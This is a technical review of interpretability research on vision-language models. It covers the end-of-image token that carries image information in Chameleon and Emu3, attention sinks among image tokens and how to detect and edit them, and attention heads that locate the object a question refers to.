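In some models, image information reaches the text mostly through a special end-of-image token, which is part of neither the image nor the question. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares two groups of models. The natively multimodal models, Chameleon and Emu3, were trained from scratch on images and text and can generate both. The others, LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, start from pretrained language models. In all six models, the end-of-image token comes after the image, so the causal mask lets it attend to every image token.

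Serra and colleagues blocked the text from attending to this one token and, in a separate run, to all the image tokens before it. The scores below are for question answering (VQAv2, from 0 to 1) and for captioning on two datasets, where the score measures similarity to human-written captions.

| Model | Blocked | VQAv2 | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
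| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | All image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| | All image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| | All image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Blocking access to the end-of-image token hurts Chameleon more than blocking access to the entire image. The larger Chameleon-34B is just as dependent on this token, and its COCO caption score falls from 0.47 to 0.01 without access to it. Emu3's captions also depend more on the end-of-image token, but its answers to questions suffer more when the image tokens are blocked. The token is therefore a narrow gate for image information in Chameleon and only a partial one in Emu3. LLaVA-OneVision shows no sign of such a gate.

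LLaVA's score of 0.00 on questions probably overstates the importance of the image tokens. Many VQAv2 questions are yes-or-no questions, and a model that had lost only the picture would answer some of them correctly by chance. Pixtral still scored 0.37 under the same block.

Patching supports the knockout results. Serra and colleagues paired pictures of different animals, such as a flamingo and a great grey owl, and followed each picture with the text "This animal is a". They then replaced the end-of-image vector in one picture's run with the vector from the other. At the best layers, the other picture's animal became more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision the replacement had no measurable effect. High attention alone would not have identified the right token. In the middle and final layers of Chameleon-7B, the last image token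 receives 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt, but blocking it lowers the COCO score only to 0.32.

Serra and colleagues suggest three causes for the gate: training from scratch, the requirement to generate images, and an image encoder that captures local detail more than meaning. Generating images cannot be enough by itself, since Janus and VILA-U also generate images and have no such gate. The two native models share all three properties, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from scratch from that of the encoder. The architecture does not make the gate inevitable. When the researchers fine-tuned the native models with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, the models learned to use other image tokens and performed nearly as well.

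### Two-way attention and longer answers

PaliGemma also makes the routes harder to tell apart, because its image vectors can depend on the question, so even a head that reads the image directly may pick up the influence of the question's words. This probably explains a difference that Lietzow and colleagues observed. In PaliGemma, the selected heads gave 50% to 90% of their attention to the image whichever question the researchers asked, but the content they picked up changed. In a causal model with the picture first, a head would have to attend elsewhere to pick up different content, but PaliGemma's image tokens may already reflect whether the question asked for the pictured or the usual colour.

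Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, argue that PaliGemma-3B develops its text representations first and retrieves visual information only in its last layers. They took vectors from layers 2 to 4 and inserted them into layers 15 to 17 of the 18-layer model. They measured the change in the output distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.20 when they replaced the vectors of image tokens and 34.23 when they replaced those of text tokens.

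The low figure for image tokens is compatible with their view that image vectors change little across layers. But the figure would also be low if the last layers hardly read the image tokens, whatever those tokens contained. The comparison with text is also unfair, because the text group includes the position that produces the output. Overwriting that position with a vector from an early layer just before the end erases nearly all the model's work on its answer.

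Shanbhag and colleagues' attention figures have a similar problem. They compare the average weight per token and find that text tokens receive more, but the model has 1,024 image tokens, so a weight of only 0.0005 on each adds up to about half of a head's attention. The peak they report in layer 16, an average of 0.0013, is impossible for that many tokens because the weights would add up to more than one. The claim of late retrieval may be right for PaliGemma, but this study supports it only weakly.

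One of their results bears on the length of the answer. They removed the heads that attend most to the image and had another model judge the output. With 20 heads removed, the share of acceptable captions fell from 83% to 66%, while the share of correct answers to questions stayed at 68%. The samples were small, and question accuracy rose to 72% when they removed five or ten heads, but the direction matches the other evidence. Chameleon and Emu3 lost proportionally more on captions than on questions when Serra and colleagues blocked the end-of-image token, and the descriptions that Kaduri and colleagues collected lost about half their score when the generated words could not attend to the image. Qwen3-VL-4B barely needed that access for a one-word answer.

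A summary in the question's words may be enough for one fact, but to write a long description, a model has to keep returning to details that the summary left out. Salazar and colleagues took a step towards testing this by supplying the start of an answer, such as "The circle is located at the", and patching just before the decisive word. The preferred routes stayed the same, but the answer still gave only a single fact, and they say their experiments do not cover captioning or multi-step visual reasoning. For full descriptions, the evidence about routes comes mainly from knockouts, which cannot distinguish the route a model normally takes from the one it falls back on.

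## Does high attention to an image token mean that the model is reading it?

High attention to an image token often doesn't mean that the model is using its content. Vision-language models give much of their attention to a few image tokens, called attention sinks, whatever the question is. In most models tested, these tokens add little to the answer. A sink on a patch of sky can receive more attention than a bus even when the model describes the bus correctly. Sinks also distort experiments that score heads by which tokens they attend to, block attention, or swap image vectors between runs.

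### Attention sinks in text models

Text-only models have sinks too. The most common one is the start token, a marker at the beginning of the prompt, but commas, full stops and line breaks can also become sinks. Elhage and colleagues observed that when no token is relevant to a head, the head often puts its attention weight on a sink and writes almost nothing, because the sink's value vector is small.

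A sink has to attract many different queries. Suppose that every query in a head is a fixed vector $c$ plus a part $\delta_t$ that depends on the position. The score against a sink with key $k_*$ is then

$$\frac{q_t\cdot k_*}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\frac{c\cdot k_*+\delta_t\cdot k_*}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

If $k_*$ points in the same direction as $c$, the first term is large and the same everywhere, so the sink scores highly whatever the current word is. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar summary of earlier research on text models, in which the sink's key acts as a bias and its value is near zero.

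Sinks also stand out in the residual stream. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that a few numbers in a sink's vector, always at the same positions, are far larger than the rest. These massive activations appear before the high attention does, probably because feed-forward networks in the early layers write them and the residual stream preserves them.

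### Image tokens that resemble the start token

Kang and colleagues noticed that in LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps, the same few image patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup", although the patches showed neither. The vectors at those patches had massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, out of 4,096. The start token's massive activations are in the same two dimensions, and so are those of Llama 2, the text model from which LLaVA-1.5 is derived. The dimensions depend on the language model, and in Qwen2-VL-7B they are 458 and 2570.

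This gives a detection rule that doesn't use attention weights. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of sink dimensions and $n$ the width of the vector, the sink value of a token is

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x[i]^2}},$$

and the token counts as a sink if $\phi(x)\ge 20$. The threshold is strict. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a value of 20 means that a single number accounts for $20^2/4096$, or about 10%, of the squared length, 400 times an even share. Across 100 questions, the image tokens with high attention fell into two clearly separate groups, one with low sink values and one with high ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sinks appear in layer 2 and persist until the last layer.

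Most sinks lie in the background, as do most image tokens. On one dataset with labelled objects, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. On another, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. A sink is therefore about half to two thirds as likely as an average image token to fall on a labelled object. Because some sinks do fall on objects, researchers cannot assume that an object's region contains no sinks.

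To test whether the model needs these sink tokens, Kang and colleagues used attention knockout to stop text positions from attending to them. Accuracy on POPE's object questions hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. The drop is surprising because Neo and colleagues replaced 40 random image tokens in the same model with almost no effect. One possible reason is that Kang and colleagues drew new random tokens at every layer. At eight tokens per layer, about 200 of the 576 image tokens would be blocked in at least one layer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency, and also that knockout puts the model in an unnatural state. But the finding that the model doesn't need sinks on POPE doesn't depend on the comparison with random tokens. It also fits their measurement that sinks add much less to the text positions than other image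 tokens do.

### Giving the sinks' attention to the rest of the image

If the weight on sinks does nothing useful, the model might do better with that weight elsewhere. Kang and colleagues built a method on this idea, which needs no training. It first selects heads that seem to look at the content of the picture. It drops any head that gives less than 0.2 of its attention to the image, and for the others it computes

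$$r=\frac{\text{attention to image tokens that are not sinks}}{\text{attention to all image tokens}} .$$

Heads with a high enough $r$ count as image-centric. In these heads, the method takes 60% of the weight from every sink, including text sinks such as the start token, and adds it to the other image tokens in proportion to the attention they already receive. If $\Omega$ is the total weight taken and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of image tokens that are not sinks, each of them gets

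$$A'_{t,s}=A_{t,s}\left(1+\frac{\Omega}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}}A_{t,j}}\right).$$

The table shows some of the results. VizWiz contains photographs taken by blind people, and MMVP contains pairs of pictures that CLIP has trouble telling apart.

| Model | GQA | VizWiz | POPE accuracy | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 3.3 → 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.3 → 64.9 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 85.5 → 86.6 | 24.7 → 28.0 |
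| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 51.3 → 56.7 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The researchers chose the threshold for $r$ separately for each type of task, using a tenth of the questions from some of the benchmarks they tested on. Selecting heads was essential, because when they applied the method to every head in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero.

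These results don't show that image sinks had been lowering the model's accuracy, because most of the moved weight probably comes from the text. For example, a head might give 0.60 of its attention to the start token and 0.30 to the image, including 0.06 on image sinks. Its $r$ is 0.8, the threshold for general questions. The method moves $0.6\times(0.60+0.06)=0.396$, and only 0.036 of this comes from image sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues later tested a version that moves only the weight on image sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised attention to the object in question by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed flat, as it did in InternVL3.5-8B. The earlier gains may therefore come from giving the image more attention overall, though the two studies also used different models and chose heads differently.

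### Sinks from the image encoder

Some image tokens already stand out before they reach the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, most image vectors leave the CLIP encoder with a length below 60, but three to five per picture exceed 100. These long vectors, or encoder sinks, also draw extra attention in the language model. Their large activations are in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, which differ from the two that mark the start token and the sinks that form inside the language model.

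Over 1,000 image-question pairs, each encoder sink received an average of 1.13% of the attention from the generated words, compared with 1.27% for each sink formed in the language model and 0.1532% for each ordinary image token. These are probably percentages of the attention to the image, not of all attention. Otherwise, with 576 image tokens, the ordinary ones would together receive almost 90% of all attention, far more than other studies of LLaVA report for the whole image in most layers. If so, an encoder sink receives about 6.5 times an even share of the attention to the image, and four of them together receive less than 5%.

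Luo and colleagues warn that earlier work may have confused the two kinds of sink. But their measurements suggest that Kang and colleagues' detection rule mostly misses encoder sinks, because it checks only dimensions 1415 and 2533. If so, the masking test left encoder sinks in place and is weak evidence about whether the model needs them. The redistribution method would have strengthened them, because it treats them as ordinary image tokens and adds weight in proportion to existing attention. An encoder sink would gain about seven times as much weight as an ordinary token.

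To find out what encoder sinks contain, Luo and colleagues cut image tokens off from each other, ran them through the language model and decoded the result into words. In 300 pictures of cats, the sinks mostly decoded to words related to "cat", and in 300 pictures of people, to words related to "person". Other image tokens produced far fewer related words. Luo and colleagues also found that, in CLIP, patches from all over the foreground or background attend to the sinks, while an ordinary patch receives attention mainly from its neighbours. They take both results as evidence that encoder sinks hold a coarse summary of the picture. The decoded words are better evidence than the attention pattern, which shows that many patches attend to a sink but not that the sink has gathered information from them.

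They then gave the model only the encoder sinks, or only the other image tokens, on 600 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o had rated how complex each picture was and how much each question concerned the whole picture. With only a handful of sinks as visual input, the model did well on simple pictures. On complex pictures with questions about details, removing the sinks improved its performance. Some of the success on simple pictures may not depend on the sinks' content, because one of the benchmarks is ScienceQA, and LLaVA-1.5 can answer many of its questions without an image.

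Moving the encoder sinks to the front of the image sequence lets all later image tokens attend to them. This raised Molmo-7B's score on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, from 49.4 to 51.2. Across four models, the average score on four other benchmarks rose by 0.02 to 0.42 points, which is too little to show that the models make much use of the new order.

### Which models have strong sinks, and where do they come from?

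Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured sinks in ten newer models on V\*, a set of high-resolution pictures with a box around the object the question asks about. They averaged attention over heads and over the question's tokens, and counted an image token outside the box as a sink if it received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. The table shows the results at the layer where sinks are strongest, excluding the first quarter of each model's layers.

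| Model | Language model | Sinks per picture | Share of attention within the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% |
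| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81% |

Seven of the ten models exceed 15%, the researchers' threshold for a model with strong sinks. When the researchers replaced the question with a generic prompt, the set of sinks hardly changed.

They conclude that sinks come from the language model. Their best evidence comes from InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share an image encoder but have different language models. Sinks hold 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, so the encoder alone probably doesn't determine how strong the sinks are. But the two models also differ in training, and the choice of language model isn't the only factor, since the small models built on Qwen3 have much weaker sinks than the large ones.

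Luo and colleagues measured different tokens, so their findings don't necessarily contradict this one. The stricter definition of a sink requires 100 times an even share of attention, which in LLaVA-1.5 would be 17% of all the attention within the image. An encoder sink averages 1.13%, so it would normally not qualify. The ten models also don't include LLaVA-1.5. Most plausibly, language models create the very strong sinks, and encoders contribute weaker ones with useful content.

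The encoder's unusually long vectors could still be linked to the language model's sinks if the encoder influences which patch becomes a sink. In Pixtral, the choice of patch probably doesn't depend on what the patch shows, because the sink is always at the same place in the grid. For other models, one could replace those vectors with ordinary ones and check whether the language model's sinks disappear, move or stay where they are.

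### How a large weight can add so little

To explain what turns an image token into a sink, Zhang, Martin and colleagues compared its key with the key of the text sink. In each head, they first subtracted the average image key $\bar{k}$ from both and then took the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\tilde{c}_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar{k})\cdot(k_*-\bar{k})}{\lVert k_j-\bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_*-\bar{k}\rVert} .$$

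In all seven models with strong sinks, this measure ranked a sink above an ordinary image token at least 99% of the time. The length of the residual vector, a rough stand-in for massive activations, worked for the Qwen3 models and Pixtral but failed for Gemma-4.

When the researchers gave eight randomly chosen image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B the text sink's key, those tokens' share of the attention within the image rose from 0% to 97%. With random keys of the same length, their share was only 4%. The 97% result follows almost directly from the definition of attention, since a token with the text sink's key gets almost the same score as the sink. The experiment shows how a sink attracts attention, but not which part of the model gives the sink its key.

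The finding provides a way to remove sinks. If a token's cosine exceeds 0.5, the edit moves its key along the text sink's direction $\hat{u}$ until it matches the median image key in that direction:

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\left(k_j\cdot\hat{u}-\operatorname*{median}_{i}\,(k_i\cdot\hat{u})\right)\hat{u} .$$

Values and queries stay the same. The table shows what happened on V\* in the four models with strong sinks and ordinary full attention.

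| Model | Text sink's share of attention | Most-attended image token is on the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

The attention went back to the text sink, which is why the paper calls that attention "borrowed". This shift is mostly the same rescaling as in a knockout, and the text sink gains the most because it already has the most weight. The answers barely changed, which is more informative than the shift in attention.

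The following example shows why. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that the researchers measured. A head at the last position gives 0.16 of its attention to the question's words and the rest to three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of output at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token (text sink) | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Image sink on the sky | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
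| Patch of the bus | 0.04 | 10 | 0.40 |

The patch of the bus has a fifth of the image sink's weight but contributes 2.5 times as much. Now suppose the edit removes the sink and its weight of 0.20 goes to the start token. If the outputs of the two sinks point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.75, the head's output changes by only

$$0.16\sqrt{2-2\times 0.75}\approx 0.11 .$$

In the four real models, the value vector of an image sink is less than a tenth as long as that of a typical image token. Its cosine similarity with the text sink's value vector is 0.7 to 0.8. At the layer where they are strongest, image sinks take 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

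Short value vectors only partly explain why sinks matter so little. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a sink receives 1,259 times an even share of attention on average. Even with a value vector a tenth as long as usual, it could contribute about 126 times as much as a typical patch with an even share. Target patches often get 10 to 100 times an even share, so a single sink may contribute as much as a relevant patch. But the sink's contribution mostly duplicates the text sink's, which contains little information about the picture.

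Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, tokens can attend only to a window of nearby positions, and at the standard image size the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. Shrinking the image so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window cut attention to the most-attended image token to between a fifth and a third of its previous level. These image sinks seem to replace the missing text sink, but their value vectors are of ordinary size and they supply most of the attention output in their layers. Editing their keys changed Gemma-4-12B's output substantially. A token that receives high attention can therefore have real influence, as the end-of-image token in Chameleon also does.

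### Sinks at different depths

The effect of sinks on an attention map depends on the layer. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) compared the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention when a model was asked different questions about the same picture. In early and late layers, these were nearly the same tokens for every question. In the layers between, they changed with the question. For example, attention went to a menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso, and to a clock when it was about the time. In LLaVA-1.5, attention depended least on fixed regions at layer 24, about three quarters of the way through the 7B model. This fits Neo and colleagues' finding that the last position reads information about objects in the second half of the model.

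Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that attention sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B appear around half depth and last until the second-to-last layer. The most-attended image token lay on the target in 80% of pictures at the best layer, but in none at layer 30 of 36, where sinks are strongest.

Early attention that ignores the question may still be useful. The knockout results on LLaVA-1.5 suggest that the question's words take up general information about the whole picture in the first few layers, which would also produce the same attention pattern for every question. Song and Yoo's measure probably includes tokens that the model does read, because the top 5% of LLaVA's image tokens is about 29 tokens, and only a handful are sinks.

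Song and Yoo also tried steering attention towards relevant regions identified by a separate vision model. In the chosen layer, they added 5 to the attention scores of image tokens inside the region and subtracted 2 from the scores of the other image tokens. Doing this only at layer 24 raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 44.0 to 54.6 on TextVQA and from 57.1 to 62.3 on GQA. Random regions of the same size gave 43.1 and 57.0, so the gain depends on choosing the right region. The gain doesn't show that sinks caused the original errors, because the region adds information from another model and Song and Yoo did not separately test the effect of suppressing sinks.

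### What sinks do to tracing experiments

Sinks affect attention maps most directly. Zhang, Martin and colleagues used the maps to choose where a model should zoom in when it became uncertain. With Qwen3-VL-8B's original map, the crop missed the target 78% of the time, compared with 10% after they edited the keys. The model still answered 73% of the questions correctly without zooming, so high attention in the wrong place is poor evidence that the model was reading that part of the image. Value-weighted attention, which Elhage and colleagues recommend, makes sinks less prominent, but may not remove them if their weights are hundreds of times larger than other tokens'.

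Adding up a head's attention over a region can understate or overstate the head's relevance to that region. The head in the worked example gives 0.20 of its attention to the sink and 0.04 to the bus, so the bus gets 17% of its attention within the image. Without the sink, that share would be 100%. If the sink lay inside the box around the bus, a head that gave 0.20 to the sink and nothing to the bus would look more relevant than one that gave 0.10 to the bus. Excluding sinks before adding up the weights prevents both errors. Another option is to subtract the head's score for an uninformative question, since a sink attracts attention under both questions.

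Ranking heads by their total attention to the image is even riskier. In each model with strong sinks, the heads that attended most to sinks attended least to the target. Heads that put about 80% of their image attention on sinks gave the target only a tenth of an even share, while heads that put less than half on sinks gave it 10 to 30 times an even share. Kang and colleagues found a related difference in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Hiding the image from the heads they had selected as image-centric lowered POPE accuracy more than hiding it from random heads, while hiding it from all the heads they had not selected made relatively little difference.

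Blocking a sink in a knockout experiment removes little image information but increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens. In the worked example, blocking the whole image multiplies those weights by $1/0.76$, or 1.32, while blocking every image token except the sink multiplies them by $1/0.96$, or 1.04. It is easy to run both versions as a check. Both remove the bus, so if their results differ, the sink is responsible. It also helps to compare the results with those from blocking random tokens that hold a similar share of attention, since blocking an equal number of ordinary tokens would rescale the weights much less.

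This matters for the early dip in LLaVA-1.5, which came mostly from patches outside the objects named in the question. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues checked for encoder sinks by leaving out patches with unusually long encoder vectors, but they did not check for the sinks that form in the language model from layer 2 onwards, which also lie mostly in the background. Repeating the experiment without blocking those tokens would show how much of the dip remains.

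Patching has a different problem, because encoder sinks may hold information about objects elsewhere in the picture. Suppose an experimenter changes a photograph of a bus into one of a tram, and the encoder stores the vehicle's identity in a sink on the sky as well as in the vehicle's own patches. Restoring only the vehicle's patches would leave "tram" in the sink. Restoring the sink might bring back "bus", and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model reads the sky to identify the vehicle. This is probably rare for small objects, since Neo and colleagues removed most mentions of them by replacing only the object's own tokens and their neighbours. It is a greater concern for large main objects, because the encoder sinks decoded to those.

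Sinks can also fall on different patches in the two pictures. If a sink formed in the language model, copying its vector to the position of an ordinary patch would probably create a new sink there, and the opposite swap would remove one. To separate these effects, researchers can mark both kinds of sink in both runs, then copy the vectors of the object's tokens and of the sinks, separately and together. Replacing all the image tokens at once, as Salazar and colleagues did, avoids the problem but doesn't show where in the picture the information is.

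### Detecting and removing sinks

Each test for sinks finds a somewhat different set of tokens:

| Test | Threshold | What it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the language model's sink dimensions | 20 | Sinks formed in the language model | Needs the right dimensions for each model |
| Length of the vector in the encoder | 100 (CLIP in LLaVA-1.5) | Encoder sinks | Misses sinks formed later |
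| Attention compared with an even share | 100 times | The strongest sinks | Depends on the number of image tokens, and can include the target |
| Cosine with the text sink's key | 0.5 | Tokens that attract attention as the text sink does | Flags many other tokens in Gemma-4 |

Erasing every image token that gets more than 100 times an even share of attention works less well than editing the keys. Averaged over the upper half of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, the most-attended image token was on the target in 20% of pictures after erasing and 45% after the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, erasing lowered the figure from 62% to 50%. In that model, 85% of the tokens above the threshold were on the target.

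In Qwen3-VL-2B, the key edit created a new sink in layer 2 and lowered accuracy on V\* from 68% to 61%. Limiting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers raised accuracy to 65%, close to the 66% from a second run of the unedited model. For Gemma-4, Zhang, Martin and colleagues did not edit the keys and took their maps from the few layers with full attention, where image sinks are almost absent.

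## Which attention heads find the part of the context a question refers to?

A few percent of a model's attention heads attend to whichever object or passage a question is about. When researchers removed 20 of these heads from models that could draw a box around a described object in most photographs, the models usually put the box in the wrong place. Models that share a language model but have different image encoders have mostly the same heads for this, so the language model probably determines which heads do it. It is less clear whether those heads already did something similar before the language model was trained on images.

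### Searching by attention alone

Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, looked for heads that attend to images in general. They gave nine LLaVA-type models, with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, counting questions with one-digit answers and recorded each head's attention to the image tokens as the model produced the digit. They also measured how concentrated the attention was:

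$$C=1-\frac{\mathcal{H}}{\log_2 N},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the head's attention weights over $N$ tokens. $C$ is close to 1 if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens and lower if the weight is spread out. Their final score multiplies a head's attention to the image by a factor that grows with $C$ and favours early layers. They call the heads with the highest scores visual heads.

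These heads cluster in the early and middle layers, and the early ones matter most. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, masking the top 20 in the first third of the layers lowered accuracy on POPE by about 28 points, compared with 4 points for random heads from the same layers. Masking the top 20 in the last third lowered it by about 7 points. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the paper's tables give different accuracies for the unmasked model and may mix up two versions of LLaVA.

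None of this shows which part of the image the heads attend to. A head that puts half its attention on one attention sink in the sky would score high, because that attention is on the image and highly concentrated. The benchmarks don't show it either, because a model would fail POPE's questions whether it had lost access to one object or to the whole image.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, searched for heads that attend to a particular object. They gave the model a photograph with a description, such as "the bus on the left", and measured attention from the last word piece of the description. They kept only heads that gave enough attention to the image, at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each of these, they marked the patches with above-average attention and grouped neighbouring marked patches into clusters. If cluster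 $i$ contains a share $P_i$ of the marked patches, the spatial entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log P_i .$$

Entropy is 0 for a single cluster and 1.10 for three equal clusters. Kang and colleagues counted how often each head was among the ten with the lowest entropy across 1,000 descriptions. They call the heads with the highest counts localization heads.

The top-ranked heads find the object even though the ranking never uses its true location. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between a head's place in the ranking and how much its attention overlaps the object was above 0.7. Kang and colleagues added up the attention maps of just three heads and drew a box around the result. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the box was correct for 86.5% of the validation descriptions in RefCOCO, a dataset in which each description picks out one object in a photograph. Shikra-7B, which was trained to write box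 coordinates, scored 87.0%.

The heads have to be the same for every picture. When Kang and colleagues chose three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B separately for each picture, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.4%. On any one picture, some head will have its attention in a compact cluster around the wrong thing.

These results show that the object's location can be read from a few heads' attention maps, but not that the model uses those heads to answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* and base their own search on masking.

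### Scoring heads against a known region

Park and colleagues used visual grounding as their test. The model receives a photograph and a description, and writes the coordinates of a box around the object described. An answer counts as correct if the area shared by the model's box and the true box is at least half of the area they cover together. The true box shows which image tokens the model needs, so the researchers could score each head by its attention to those tokens. For head $h$ and example $s$, the score is

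$$\Theta_h(s)=\frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t\in Q_s}\ \Phi_{j\in K_s}\!\left[A^h_{t,j}\right],$$

where $K_s$ contains the image tokens that overlap the true box and $Q_s$ contains the positions from which the researchers measure attention. A last step combines the scores from all examples. Most earlier methods for finding retrieval heads fit this formula, and they differ in three choices:

- *The positions in $Q_s$.* They can be the tokens of the question or the tokens the model writes.
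- *The function $\Phi$.* It can add up the attention to all tokens in the box, or give 1 if the most-attended token lies in the box and 0 otherwise.
- *The combination across examples.* It can be an average, or a count of how often each head is selected.

The choice of $\Phi$ matters when a head spreads its attention. Suppose a head gives 0.03 of its attention to each of ten patches of the bus and 0.10 to a sink. Summing over the bus patches gives 0.30, but the rule based on the most-attended token gives zero because that token is the sink.

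Park and colleagues compared the options by masking the top 20 heads from each method and measuring grounding accuracy on RefCOCO. Lower accuracy means the method found more important heads. Their default method uses output tokens, the sum and the average, and each variant changes one of these choices.

| Heads masked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
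| None | 86.1% | 91.3% | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| 20 random heads | 86.0% | 91.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Default method | 7.5% | 20.4% | 8.8% | 32.0% |
| Question tokens instead of output tokens | 7.7% | 51.1% | 15.8% | 45.7% |
| Most-attended token instead of sum | 8.1% | 33.6% | 7.9% | 64.0% |
| Selection count instead of average | 8.0% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 37.6% |

The table supports using output tokens with 20 heads, although the advantage is negligible in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Park and colleagues conclude that the choice between question and output tokens matters a lot and the other two choices matter little, but the choice of $\Phi$ matters more than they suggest. In InternVL3.5-8B, replacing the sum changes the result by 32 points, while switching to question tokens changes it by 14.

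They attribute the advantage of output tokens to the retrieval signal being strongest while the model is producing the answer, not while it encodes the description. This makes sense for grounding. Each coordinate the model writes depends on where the object is, so the heads that supply this information should be attending to the object as the model writes. The exact choice of output token doesn't seem to matter. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, heads selected from one random output token were as important as heads selected from all of them. The method also needs little data, since 5 to 10 examples gave nearly the same top heads as 200.

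### What happens without these heads

Park and colleagues call the heads selected by the default method Visual Retrieval Heads. Twenty of them make up 1.7% to 2.6% of all heads in the four models in the table. They repeated the test on RefCOCO with seven more models, including PaliGemma2-10B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision. Masking the Visual Retrieval Heads lowered accuracy in these seven from 69–93% to 5–21%, while masking random heads never lowered it by more than 8 points. The abstract gives the largest drop as 80 points, but the detailed results for InternVL3-8B show a drop of 85.

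Performance doesn't fall steadily as more heads are removed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 79.3% without its top five heads but only 9.7% without its top ten. The remaining heads may compensate for the missing ones until too few are left, or the ranking may put some of the most important heads between sixth and tenth place.

The random control is weaker than it could be because its heads came from the rest of the model and were not matched by layer. The 20 heads it is compared with all lie in layers 14 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in layers 17 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. This difference in layers could explain part of the 80-point drop, but probably not all of it.

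Park and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its retrieval heads masked still almost always wrote boxes in a format a program could read, but put them in the wrong place. Answers in words could also be well formed but wrong. When asked for the colour of a utility bike, a model correctly answered "purple" with all its heads, but without the retrieval heads it wrote that the bike was not clearly visible. These errors resemble the fluent but wrong answers that Wu, Wang and colleagues got from text models without retrieval heads.

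The correctly formatted boxes are some evidence that masking these heads doesn't break the model in general, but a pattern of brackets and numbers is easy to reproduce. A harder test would be to mask the same heads while the model answers questions about a written passage, which would also show whether the heads are specific to images.

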